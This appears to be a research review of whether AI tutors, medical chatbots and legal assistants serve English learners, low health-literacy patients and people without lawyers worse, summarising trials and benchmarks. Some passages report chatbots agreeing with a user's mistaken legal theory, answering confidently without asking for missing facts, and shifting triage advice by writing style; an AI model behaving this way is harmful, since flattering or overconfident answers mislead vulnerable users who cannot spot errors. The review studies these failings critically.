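All 11 models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But progress during 2025 was uneven. OpenAI's gap fell from 8.7 points with GPT-4.1 to 5.9 with GPT-5. Google's hardly changed, from 9.4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 8.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's fell from 9.2 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 8.2 with Sonnet 4, then rose to 8.4 with Sonnet 4.5.

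### Marking and policing English learners' writing

Students who are still learning English can have trouble with AI even when their work is correct, because some schools and exam boards use software to mark essays or detect AI-written text. In 2012, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human marks with those from e-rater, a program made by the testing company ETS, on the TOEFL English test and the GRE, an exam for graduate-school applicants. The marks were similar for most groups, but e-rater gave test-takers from mainland China higher marks than the human markers did, an error in the test-takers' favour.

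Early AI detectors were much worse for non-native English writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they flagged very few essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors flag predictable wording, and people with small vocabularies tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though AI had now edited them.

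This bias is avoidable. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues at ETS built detectors using a large, carefully chosen sample of GRE essays and found near-perfect accuracy with no bias against non-native speakers. However, a detector that works on one exam may not work on ordinary homework, where topics and writers vary much more.

A course tutor can also be less useful to students who ask questions in their native language instead of English. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (Shen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4 tutor built for a university data science course. Before answering, the tutor picks the ten passages from the course materials that seem most relevant. When the researchers asked conceptual questions in Mandarin, an average of only 5.7 of the ten passages matched those picked for the same questions in English. Translating the questions into English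 first raised the average to 7.0. The different passages were not necessarily worse, but the researchers judged that the Mandarin search had failed and added a translation step to the tutor.

### Which students learn more with AI?

Trials can directly measure how much students learn from a tutor, which the tutor's accuracy does not determine. Some trials report results separately for weaker and stronger students.

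*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some classes practised maths with only their textbook and notes. Others also had either a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT or a guarded version, which had the correct solution in its instructions and was meant to give hints instead of answers. Everyone then took a test without help. Compared with using only the textbook and notes, the ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered test marks by 17%. The guarded version raised practice marks by 127% and made almost no difference to test marks.

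A working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, splits these effects by students' grades from the year before. The table shows the change compared with the textbook group, in points out of 100.

| Tool and outcome | Students with below-median grades | Students with above-median grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, practice | +17.8 | +10.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot, test | −4.2 | −6.8 |
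| Guarded tutor, practice | +38.0 | +34.3 |
| Guarded tutor, test | −1.4 | +0.5 |

The two groups differ significantly only in the first row. Weaker students gained more from the ordinary chatbot while they could use it, but there is no good evidence that their losses on the test differed from those of stronger students. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

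The researchers also compared students with and without a private tutor, which is closer to the question of dependence because a tutor is another source of help. With the ordinary chatbot, students who had a tutor gained more in practice, about 16 points compared with 9 for those without. On the test, students with a tutor lost 4.8 points and those without lost 6.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The school was not disadvantaged, though. About three-quarters of the students had two parents with degrees, and 62% had a private tutor.

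The ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answer to each practice problem. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' practice marks, but the researchers found no evidence that it lowered their marks on the matching test questions. They concluded that students were mostly copying answers, right or wrong, without learning from them. Current models are far better at school maths, but students can copy a correct answer just as easily. Despite the harm, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the textbook group.

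More recent evidence from China supports the same conclusion. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students who started using AI at different times. Homework marks rose by 18% after students started using it, but monthly exam marks fell by 20% within six months. This is weaker evidence of cause than the Turkish trial because students were not randomly assigned to use AI, though it covers 30 months and nine subjects.

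AI can also improve learning, but the weakest students may not benefit most. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they learned a new topic. Those students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The benefit was still there a week later, but it was concentrated among middle-performing students.

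### The Khanmigo trial

In the longest trial, *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo for two school years with students who were already behind. Khanmigo is an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, designed to give hints rather than answers. The trial took place during daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy's practice exercises with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which often included other practice software.

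The programme raised maths scores by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or roughly 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. In the second year, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. That estimate adjusts for students who left the remedial sessions after their scores improved. It assumes the programme did nothing more for them after they left, so it is too high if they kept some of the benefit.

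Oreopoulos and Low found no significant difference in the effect by earlier maths score, special-education status or eligibility for free or cheaper school meals. This is weak evidence that everyone gained equally. The average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations per term, and for special education and school meals the trial could rule out only differences larger than about 0.05, so students in special education could have gained twice as much as the others or nothing at all. The trial also can't show whether struggling students gained less than strong ones, because everyone in it had needed remedial maths.

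The study also can't isolate the effect of the AI. The gains per hour of practice were similar to those that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have contributed nothing. In the second year, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on ready-made prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

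Khanmigo may have given the weakest students worse answers, but students used it so little that even a large difference in quality would barely have affected their test scores. The more immediate problem was that students had to ask the tutor for help, and Khan Academy's leaders have since acknowledged that students often struggle to put their questions into words. In January 2026 the organisation made the chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students used it.

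In a companion trial with more than 6,000 students in the same district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) found that AI support after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to be correct. The evidence of lasting learning was weaker.

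## Do patients with low health literacy get worse medical answers?

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information and to describe one's own condition. A patient with low health literacy might get worse advice from an AI system because the system reacts to their writing style, or because their message leaves out an important fact. Most studies test only one of these causes, which probably explains much of why their results disagree.

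### The same symptoms in a different style

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025) changed the style of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a patient question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Software altered every message in nine ways. In one example, a melanoma patient asks about a new rash. The dramatic version begins "Oh god, I've developed a rash", and in the uncertain version the patient only thinks they have one.

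GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or referral. A model may give different advice when it gets the same message twice, so the researchers measured this random variation on the original messages and subtracted it. The table shows what remained for advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only cases that had a clinician's answer for comparison.

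| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice moved towards self-care | Advice wrongly moved towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
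| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

MIT News reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-care advice, but that figure counts changes in both directions, and the shift towards self-care was smaller. The shift still matters because the last column counts patients who should have had more care. Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because the models also stopped telling some people to seek care they didn't need, so the problem would not show up in a test that reported only the average.

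The study is weaker evidence about low health literacy than about style. No real patient wrote in these styles. The researchers chose typos and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience of technology, and typos did not significantly shift the answers towards self-care. Dramatic language had the largest effect, but it has no obvious link to health literacy. Uncertain language can also change a message's meaning. "I think I have a rash" is weaker evidence of a rash than "I have a rash", so a doctor might reasonably respond differently.

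Women fared worse than men in several comparisons. After most of the alterations, the models were more likely to drop the advice to see a clinician if the patient was a woman, including when she needed to see one. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to manage at home. When the message contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women.

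Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all signs of gender and asked the models to guess it. No model was right more than 60% of the time, yet patients a model took for women were at a similar disadvantage, possibly because the models guess gender partly from how serious the illness sounds. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it took for women, so it may have been labelling the milder cases as female.

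The researchers then tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases that came mostly from medical exam questions. Every alteration they tried lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and the loss was about the same whether the model read a written case or interviewed a simulated patient. Capital letters and a swapped gender lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, which is a little odd because the two changes have so little in common. The models seem to have been generally fragile rather than biased against one style, and the paper does not claim that any one change will reliably lower performance.

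Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave altered cases to 36 medical students and four models. Changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. The students also recommended self-care more often, by about 37 percentage points on average, while the models almost never did when the researchers asked them directly. Excessive caution can also harm the people with the fewest alternatives, because an unnecessary visit is a serious expense for someone without insurance but a small nuisance for someone with good coverage.

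### Patients with limited English

The typos in these messages are random letters, as in "pastV feWw days". People who learned English as adults make quite different mistakes, so the typo results are weak evidence about patients with limited English. More than 25 million people in the US speak English less than "very well", according to census data cited in *Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025).

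Huang and colleagues interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients through the US health system, including interpreters, caseworkers and community health workers. The interviews are more informative about whether patients would catch an AI error than about how often errors occur, because the study measured no error rates and much of each interview was about sketched scenarios of AI use. Most of the helpers had used AI at work and had run into wrong information or bad translations. They could correct these because nearly all were fluent in Spanish and English, and they worried that their clients could not. One thought AI translation really works only for bilingual people.

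The helpers also described patients who nod along to the doctor and the interpreter out of respect, then leave without having understood. Such patients might also say yes when a chatbot asks "Does that make sense?", even if they haven't understood its answer.

Even a patient's language can be hard to establish. Some patients from Guatemala speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al and have limited Spanish, but ask for a Spanish interpreter because one is easier to get. An AI system that lets users choose a language would probably record them as Spanish speakers, and its accuracy in Spanish would not show how well it served them.

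Other obstacles arise before clients ask a chatbot their first question. One helper made a flyer with a code that families could scan to hear information in Q'anjob'al, but many didn't know how to scan it. Some clients avoid giving personal details because they fear immigration enforcement. Most helpers thought their clients would tell a chatbot their symptoms but would hesitate to create an account.

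The helpers nonetheless saw advantages in AI. Patients wait a long time for interpreters, and at one clinic the interpreters must translate word for word and aren't allowed to step in when they notice a misunderstanding. A chatbot could explain a term without the patient having to admit to the doctor that they hadn't understood. For these patients, the alternative to a chatbot may be a rushed appointment or no appointment at all.

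### A simulated patient asks about antidepressants

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI system understands patients with different levels of health literacy. The system, which helps to choose an antidepressant, asks about the patient's illness, medicines and past treatment. It matches each thing the patient mentions to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary by searching for possible entries and having a language model pick the best one. Only that pick goes on to a statistical model, which estimates how likely the patient is to do well on each drug. If the language model picks the wrong entry, the right one has no influence on the recommendation, even if the search found it.

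The researchers ran 500 conversations in which a language model played the patient. They created 60 medical histories from US health records and had the simulated patients describe them in different styles. When asked about medication, a patient with limited health literacy might say "just my morning pill you know, the one for my nerves." A patient with moderate health literacy might say they take Prozac every morning, and a proficient one might say they take 20 milligrams of fluoxetine (the generic name for Prozac) daily.

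The system ranked the right medical concept first 47.6% of the time for patients with limited health literacy, 69.6% for those at the middle level and 81.9% for proficient patients. It failed to rank the right concept first nearly three times as often for patients with limited literacy as for proficient ones. Shawon and colleagues also scored the system's recommendations with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong recommendations and missed ones. The score was 0.73 for proficient patients and 0.48 for those with limited literacy.

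The system, which is meant for people with depression, was also less accurate when patients sounded depressed. It ranked the right concept first 62.0% of the time for simulated patients who gave short, flat, withdrawn answers.

These large gaps combine two problems. If a patient says they "talked to someone" and the system fails to recognise psychotherapy, it has misread ordinary language. If the patient says "my morning pill", nobody could work out that the pill is fluoxetine. A doctor would ask for its name or to see the box. Shawon and colleagues treat the vague and precise versions as the same medical information in different words, though the vague one contains less information. The system still failed in the second case, because it gave advice without getting a fact it needed, but training it on more colloquial speech would fix only the first problem.

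### How realistic are simulated patients?

Shawon and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated patients with real ones, though they plan a trial. Two human annotators could usually tell which style a simulated patient was using. This shows that the styles are distinct but not that they are realistic, since a caricature would also be easy to recognise.

The model playing the patient has the full medical history and instructions to describe it vaguely. A real patient may not know why they take a pill, but might be able to read its name off the box in the kitchen. The simulation could therefore make some things too easy and others too hard. GPT-4.1 both played the patient and ran the system being tested, which might have made the two sides unusually good at interpreting each other's messages, or made them miss the same things.

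Researchers represent low health literacy in different ways. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, simulates patients who have trouble with dosing intervals and hide their confusion by nodding or agreeing. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, treats health literacy as a feature of the wording instead of the person. Its low-literacy questions express the same need in less technical language, and it checks whether the reply leaves out information the patient needs to judge their situation. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other, because understanding a plainly worded question is a different task from noticing that a patient hasn't understood an explanation.

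### When the data misjudge who is ill

The antidepressant study has another weakness, which even perfect simulated patients wouldn't fix. In the health records behind the recommendations, a drug counts as successful if the patient took it for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another antidepressant. As Shawon and colleagues acknowledge, whether a patient does so depends partly on insurance coverage and access to follow-up appointments. If a patient stays on a useless drug because they can't see a doctor to change it, the drug still counts as successful.

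In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's cost as a stand-in for how sick they were. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore scored Black patients as healthier than they were, which made them less likely to be chosen for extra care.

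Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its cost predictions would have found almost no error gap, because the mistake was choosing to predict costs. A test of a medical chatbot could miss an error gap in the same way if its developers score it against records from a health system that has missed or mistreated some patients' illnesses.

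### SymptomAI and its real users

The strongest evidence against a large gap comes from people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study of a chatbot that asks about symptoms and lists possible diagnoses. The chatbot ran in the Fitbit health-tracking app from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. Of these, 1,228 later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, which the researchers used as the correct answer. That diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five for 72.6% of them.

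For 517 of the conversations, doctors also read the transcript and listed their own five most likely diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were significantly more likely to include the right one, and its advantage was clearest where the doctors were unsure of their answers. This suggests that the chatbot performs fairly well when patients give little information, although the doctors might have done better if they could have asked their own questions.

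Fitbit profiles don't record education, so the evidence on education and health literacy comes from a second group. A survey company recruited 1,509 people who had recently received a diagnosis, and the chatbot's top five included it for 77.7% of them. (The main text of the paper gives the two percentages the other way round from its tables.)

Breda and colleagues found that accuracy was mostly consistent across users. It was somewhat higher for older adults, slightly higher for women, and higher for people with advanced degrees than for those with a bachelor's degree or less. People who felt confident finding health information online had a slight advantage, but confidence in understanding and judging health information made no difference. The researchers call the differences subtle and suggest that experience with illness helps people describe it.

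These results count against the idea that AI systems generally fail people with less education, but they can't rule out a moderate gap. The second group included 676 people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma and 190 with advanced degrees. With those numbers, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 7 points between them. Only 27 people had not finished high school, so the accuracy figure for them could be off by 16 points in either direction. The literacy scores were also based only on people's ratings of their own skills.

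The research probably included some highly dependent patients, since almost half of the second group had no education beyond high school. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for people who had seen a healthcare provider, which leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot because they can't see one. The second survey asked about health insurance, but the published breakdown doesn't compare insured and uninsured people. The researchers also excluded Fitbit conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words in total or gave too little information for any medical assessment. That makes sense for testing diagnosis, but it removes some of the people who found it hardest to describe their symptoms.

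The second group also never spoke to the chatbot. They filled in a survey about when their symptoms began, how severe they were and what made them better or worse, and the researchers turned the answers into a chat transcript. A patient with low health literacy may not know which details matter, but the survey asked for those details, and everyone had already received a diagnosis that might have helped them describe what had happened.

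### Why the studies disagree

The age of the models doesn't explain much. GPT-4 and Llama 3, whose answers changed with writing style, are now old, and a current model might not be affected by an exclamation mark. But the largest gap appeared with GPT-4.1, which is newer. SymptomAI's more even results came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from about the same time as GPT-4.1.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a more recent test of identity cues, using ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. Doctors wrote 60 scenarios and tested each under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender and whether they lacked insurance or transport. None of these had a significant effect on how urgently the tool advised patients to seek care, although a test of this size could miss a modest effect. The tool underestimated the urgency of more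 than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also became less urgent when friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms. These results suggest that newer systems may treat men and women more equally, but the scenarios came from doctors, who know which facts to include.

Results from simulated and real patients are probably biased in opposite directions. The simulated patients were deliberately vague, which may exaggerate the gap, while SymptomAI's filters and its reliance on providers' diagnoses may make the gap look smaller than it is. No study here measured accuracy for real patients who had no other source of medical help.

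Missing information best explains the pattern. When Gourabathina and colleagues changed the style but kept the facts, advice wrongly shifted towards self-care by about 2 to 6 points. When the simulated patients left out names and details, the gap in recognising medical concepts was 34 points. When SymptomAI's survey asked everyone for the same details, there was little or no gap. These studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are what we would expect if content matters more than style.

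Breda and colleagues randomly assigned Fitbit users to different versions of the SymptomAI chatbot. The versions that interviewed people about their symptoms were on average about 28% more accurate than a version that let users decide what to say. When the researchers later gave the same transcripts to newer Gemini models, accuracy improved only slightly, so a better model could do little to make up for facts the user had never mentioned. An Oxford trial with 1,298 people likewise found that models did far worse when members of the public described a case than when the models read it directly.

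Asking questions doesn't always get the facts, though. One SymptomAI user, who reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease (a thyroid disorder), began with just "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms, and the user replied "Headache".

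## What happens when people without a lawyer ask AI for legal help?

A self-represented litigant is someone who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. State courts hear most civil cases in the US, about 20 million a year, and about three-quarters of these involve at least one self-represented litigant, according to research compiled in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). Many of these litigants have low incomes and face problems such as eviction or unpaid wages. An older count found that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer.

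Self-representation is less common in federal courts, but it has grown quickly since ChatGPT came out. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. (Lou and Shin give 27% for 2000 to 2019, probably because their figure includes prisoners.) *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) counts only plaintiffs, and reports that the share without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025.

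Neither study proves that chatbots caused the rise in self-representation, though the pattern is consistent with that explanation. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, self-representation grew most in cases that need a lot of drafting and little where people can easily get a lawyer. In social security appeals, where the law caps representatives' fees and most claimants have a representative, it fell from 6.4% to 4.0%.

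### The same eviction, told twice

A lawyer and a tenant can describe the same case so differently that they seem to be asking different questions. In this invented example, suppose the local rule is that a landlord who accepts rent after serving an eviction notice cancels the notice, and must serve a new one before going to court. The tenant might write:

> My landlord is evicting me and I have court on the 14th. I lost my job in March and got behind but I've been catching up. He's been awful ever since my sister moved in, and he still hasn't fixed the heating even though my son has asthma. Can he really do this?

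A lawyer might describe the case like this:

> The tenant owed two months' rent when the landlord served an eviction notice on 2 May. **On 9 May the tenant paid $600 towards the arrears, and the landlord kept it.** The landlord applied to the court on 20 May without serving a new notice. The hearing is on 14 June.

The payment on 9 May decides the case. The tenant hints at it when she says she has been catching up, but she doesn't know the rule, so she has no reason to mention the date or whether the landlord kept the money. If a chatbot replies that landlords can evict people for unpaid rent and suggests a payment plan, that may suit a tenant who has paid nothing since the notice, but this tenant could lose a home she was entitled to keep without seeing anything wrong with the answer.

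In a Federal Judicial Center survey that Lou and Shin cite, judges and court clerks complained of similar problems in self-represented litigants' filings, saying that some omitted important information or buried it in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim generally rated lay people's claims below lawyers' claims about the same facts, though some lay people wrote good claims and some lawyers wrote weak ones.

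### What people leave out

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these omissions with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each student had two minutes to read the claims and facts of a real Chinese civil case, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the person suing. Each did this for 50 cases, giving 400 messages per group. Every case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had picked out the key detail for each point.

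The law students included 86.6% of the key details in their messages. The lay students included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. Of the lay students' messages, 44% left out at least one of the two key details and 20% left out both, compared with 21% and 6% of the law students' messages.

Each group had only eight people, so one or two unusually careful or careless students could have changed these figures noticeably. The law students may also have been better at remembering a legal text, a skill that doesn't help someone describe their own eviction. But the task was easier than real life because everyone had just read a court's summary of the facts. A tenant has to pick the relevant facts out of months of events, and may have much less schooling than a university student.

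The legal questions people ask AI can be very short and leave out the facts of their case. In 2023 the Czech organisation Frank Bold let the public ask GPT-4 legal questions, and *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed 3,847 queries from 1,252 people. About 70% contained no facts about the person's own case. Half the queries were 117 characters or shorter, and a few were only a word or two, such as "rent" or "divorce".

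Many of the 70% of queries that contained no facts didn't need any, because about 65% of all queries asked for general information, such as what an easement is. The other 1,349 queries asked what to do. Only 1,153 queries of any kind contained facts, so at least 196 of the requests for advice contained none, and the true number could be much higher. These counts are rough because GPT-4o sorted the queries and nobody checked the results. The website also allowed only one question and one answer at a time, which ruled out follow-up questions from GPT-4. Frank Bold collected no background information that would show whether less educated people left out more facts.

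Some people instead included far too much. The longest query was 8,499 characters long, and Kuk found a "staggering" amount of personal detail. Kuk and Harasta suspect that these users didn't know what was relevant and were afraid of leaving something out.

### How models respond to an incomplete story

Zhang and colleagues gave the students' incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4% to 7% of their answers stated outright that more information was needed. About 60% to 68% either predicted the result or gave general advice without discussing how the missing facts might change it. The rest covered different possibilities, which is more useful but leaves the user to work out which one applies.

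In one case, a farmer took a neighbour's sheep after her sheep ate his crops. The police mediated, and the farmer and neighbour signed a document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he asked whether he could sue for their value. Kimi-K2.5 replied, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss." The model didn't ask what the document said, although the farmer had mentioned it and its terms might have given her the cornstalks.

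LexPilot's main benchmark tests whether models do better when researchers tell them to ask questions. It uses 432 Chinese civil judgments, each rewritten as two consultations, one complete and one missing the facts that decide the case. Ten models had to predict whether the court granted each of the client's claims in full, in part or not at all. Another language model played the client, and the researchers told the ten models to ask it questions if they needed to.

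The table shows the results for three of the models. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mistaking a win for a loss lowers the score more than mistaking it for a partial win.

| Model | Incomplete story, no questions | After questions that missed the key facts | After the model's own questioning | After questions that drew out the key facts | Complete story |
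|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

When the models could ask their own questions, Claude regained about 40% of the score it had lost to missing facts, and GPT-5.6 Sol regained about a quarter. Across all ten models, scores after questioning were still 24% lower on average than scores with the complete story. Predictions were worse after questions on the wrong subject than after no questions, perhaps because a longer conversation made the story seem more complete. The models had trouble choosing a good question even when they had to ask one. Claude did best, but neither of its two attempts was useful in 26% of the incomplete cases.

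The scores on incomplete stories were bound to be low because experts had removed the deciding facts from every one. The benchmark therefore measures how much such omissions reduce accuracy, and the student pilot gives a rough idea of how often people make them. Together they suggest that lay people would get worse predictions than law students from the same chatbot. The researchers didn't test this directly, because they didn't compare the accuracy of the models' answers to the two groups of students.

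*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) compares the answers that different kinds of client get. The benchmark had 26 models interview simulated clients in 461 Chinese and US cases. Each case had four versions of the client, all with the same beliefs about what had happened. The cooperative client was forthcoming, the "dependent" one was unsure and deferred to the lawyer, the withdrawn one said little and the adversarial one argued.

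The models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients, mostly because the models collected fewer facts from them. Argumentative clients fared nearly as well as cooperative ones. This pattern would disadvantage people who are ashamed, afraid or used to deferring to professionals. However, "dependent" here describes how someone talks, and a confident person may also have no other source of help. Human reviewers could nearly always tell which style a simulated client was using but, as with the simulated patients, that doesn't show that real clients behave this way.

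DLawBench also tests whether a model corrects a client's mistaken legal theory. In one real case, a factory worker called Huang (not his real name) signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital. He believed it was invalid because the factory had pressured him. The appeal court cancelled the settlement on a different ground, that it was grossly unfair. Huang had signed before anyone assessed his disability, without knowing that his employer had applied the day before to have the injury officially recognised. When a simulated Huang deferred to the small model Olmo-3-32B-Think, the model based its analysis on his theory, overlooked the factory's knowledge of the application and misstated the settlement as 40,000 yuan.

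### Do legal benchmarks measure an upper bound?

Most legal benchmarks use questions written by experts, with all the relevant facts in a sensible order and most of the irrelevant ones removed. Lou and Shin call the work of getting a problem into this form "lawyering" and the work of applying the law to it "legal reasoning". They argue that a benchmark that tests only legal reasoning measures an upper bound on the model's performance, because someone else has already done the lawyering. To know whether AI helps people without lawyers, researchers need the lower bound, which is how well the model does with what those people write themselves.

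Lou and Shin also warn that progress could widen the gap. Better legal reasoning helps people most when they can supply the right facts, and some general research on missing facts suggests that training models to reason makes them less likely to decline to answer when they lack information. People without lawyers would then get more wrong answers, and they are also the least able to spot them.

The LexPilot results support part of this argument. The three models in the table had the highest scores of the ten on complete stories, but their scores also fell the most when facts were missing (by 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.06 to 0.17 for the others). Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than GLM-5.3 on complete stories but slightly lower on incomplete ones, so a model that works better for a lawyer may work worse for a tenant. But Claude Opus 5 scored highest on both kinds of story. Stronger models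 can therefore widen the gap and still give people without lawyers better answers than they had before.

A model could do better in practice than its law exam score suggests. Law exams contain harder questions than many tenants ask, and in a real conversation, unlike on a fixed exam question, a chatbot can ask for missing information.

Lou and Shin ran a small experiment to illustrate their argument. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on real law exams. They made the questions harder to read by adding either typos to every fourth, third or second word or sentences about beautiful scenery. The scenery sentences went in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after the question, or in pairs between its sentences.

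Accuracy generally fell with both kinds of change, and the models' rankings changed. But more typos didn't always lower the score, and with 100 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. All three models were small and cheap and are now old. Few people make a typo in every second word.

The more basic problem is that neither change removed any facts. A model can ignore irrelevant details and still answer the question, but it can't recover a fact the user left out, such as the $600 the landlord kept. The experiment shows that some small models were easily distracted, but it is weak evidence of how much worse legal advice gets when a lay person describes the problem. Lou and Shin call their work a primer and don't claim to have settled the question. They also wrote that every legal benchmark they knew of used questions prepared by lawyers, which LexPilot and DLawBench have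 since begun to change.

### Audits of chatbots in use

Researchers have also studied real conversations between people and chatbots about the law, and had lawyers review chatbots' advice. These studies show what people ask and what goes wrong, but none compares how accurate the answers are for different groups of users.

The JUSTICE survey compares groups only by how many of them use chatbots. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had asked a chatbot about it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Of the 233 chatbot users, 77 shared their conversations. Many wanted help with a letter or an explanation of their rights. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, asked for "a script for me to say on the phone". Others said they were frightened or asked whether the chatbot agreed with them. A chatbot that tends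 to reassure users might agree with a mistaken account, as Olmo did with Huang's, but the researchers haven't yet assessed the replies.

Nevada's courts have a chatbot that directs people representing themselves to information about family law and probate. Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues audited it as part of a Duke University course (*Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, 2026). According to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), they rated its answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. About 46% were "helpful and actionable", meaning they were correct and included a next step. About 1% were harmful, meaning they were wrong or misleading and might hurt someone who followed them. The remaining half or so fell in between.

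The low rate of harmful answers is encouraging, especially since these were real users. But auditors can judge an answer only against what the user typed. If the sample had included the tenant's message about her eviction, an auditor might well have approved the advice about a payment plan, so the true rate of harm could be higher. The chatbot was also built to point people to court information, so its results are weak evidence about ChatGPT, which readily tells people what to do.

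The Nevada figures also can't show who got the bad answers. The chatbot works in more than 50 languages, according to the state's chief justice (Herndon, 2025, *Technology and Justice*). If its harmful answers went mostly to people writing in a few of those languages, the overall figure of 1% wouldn't show it.

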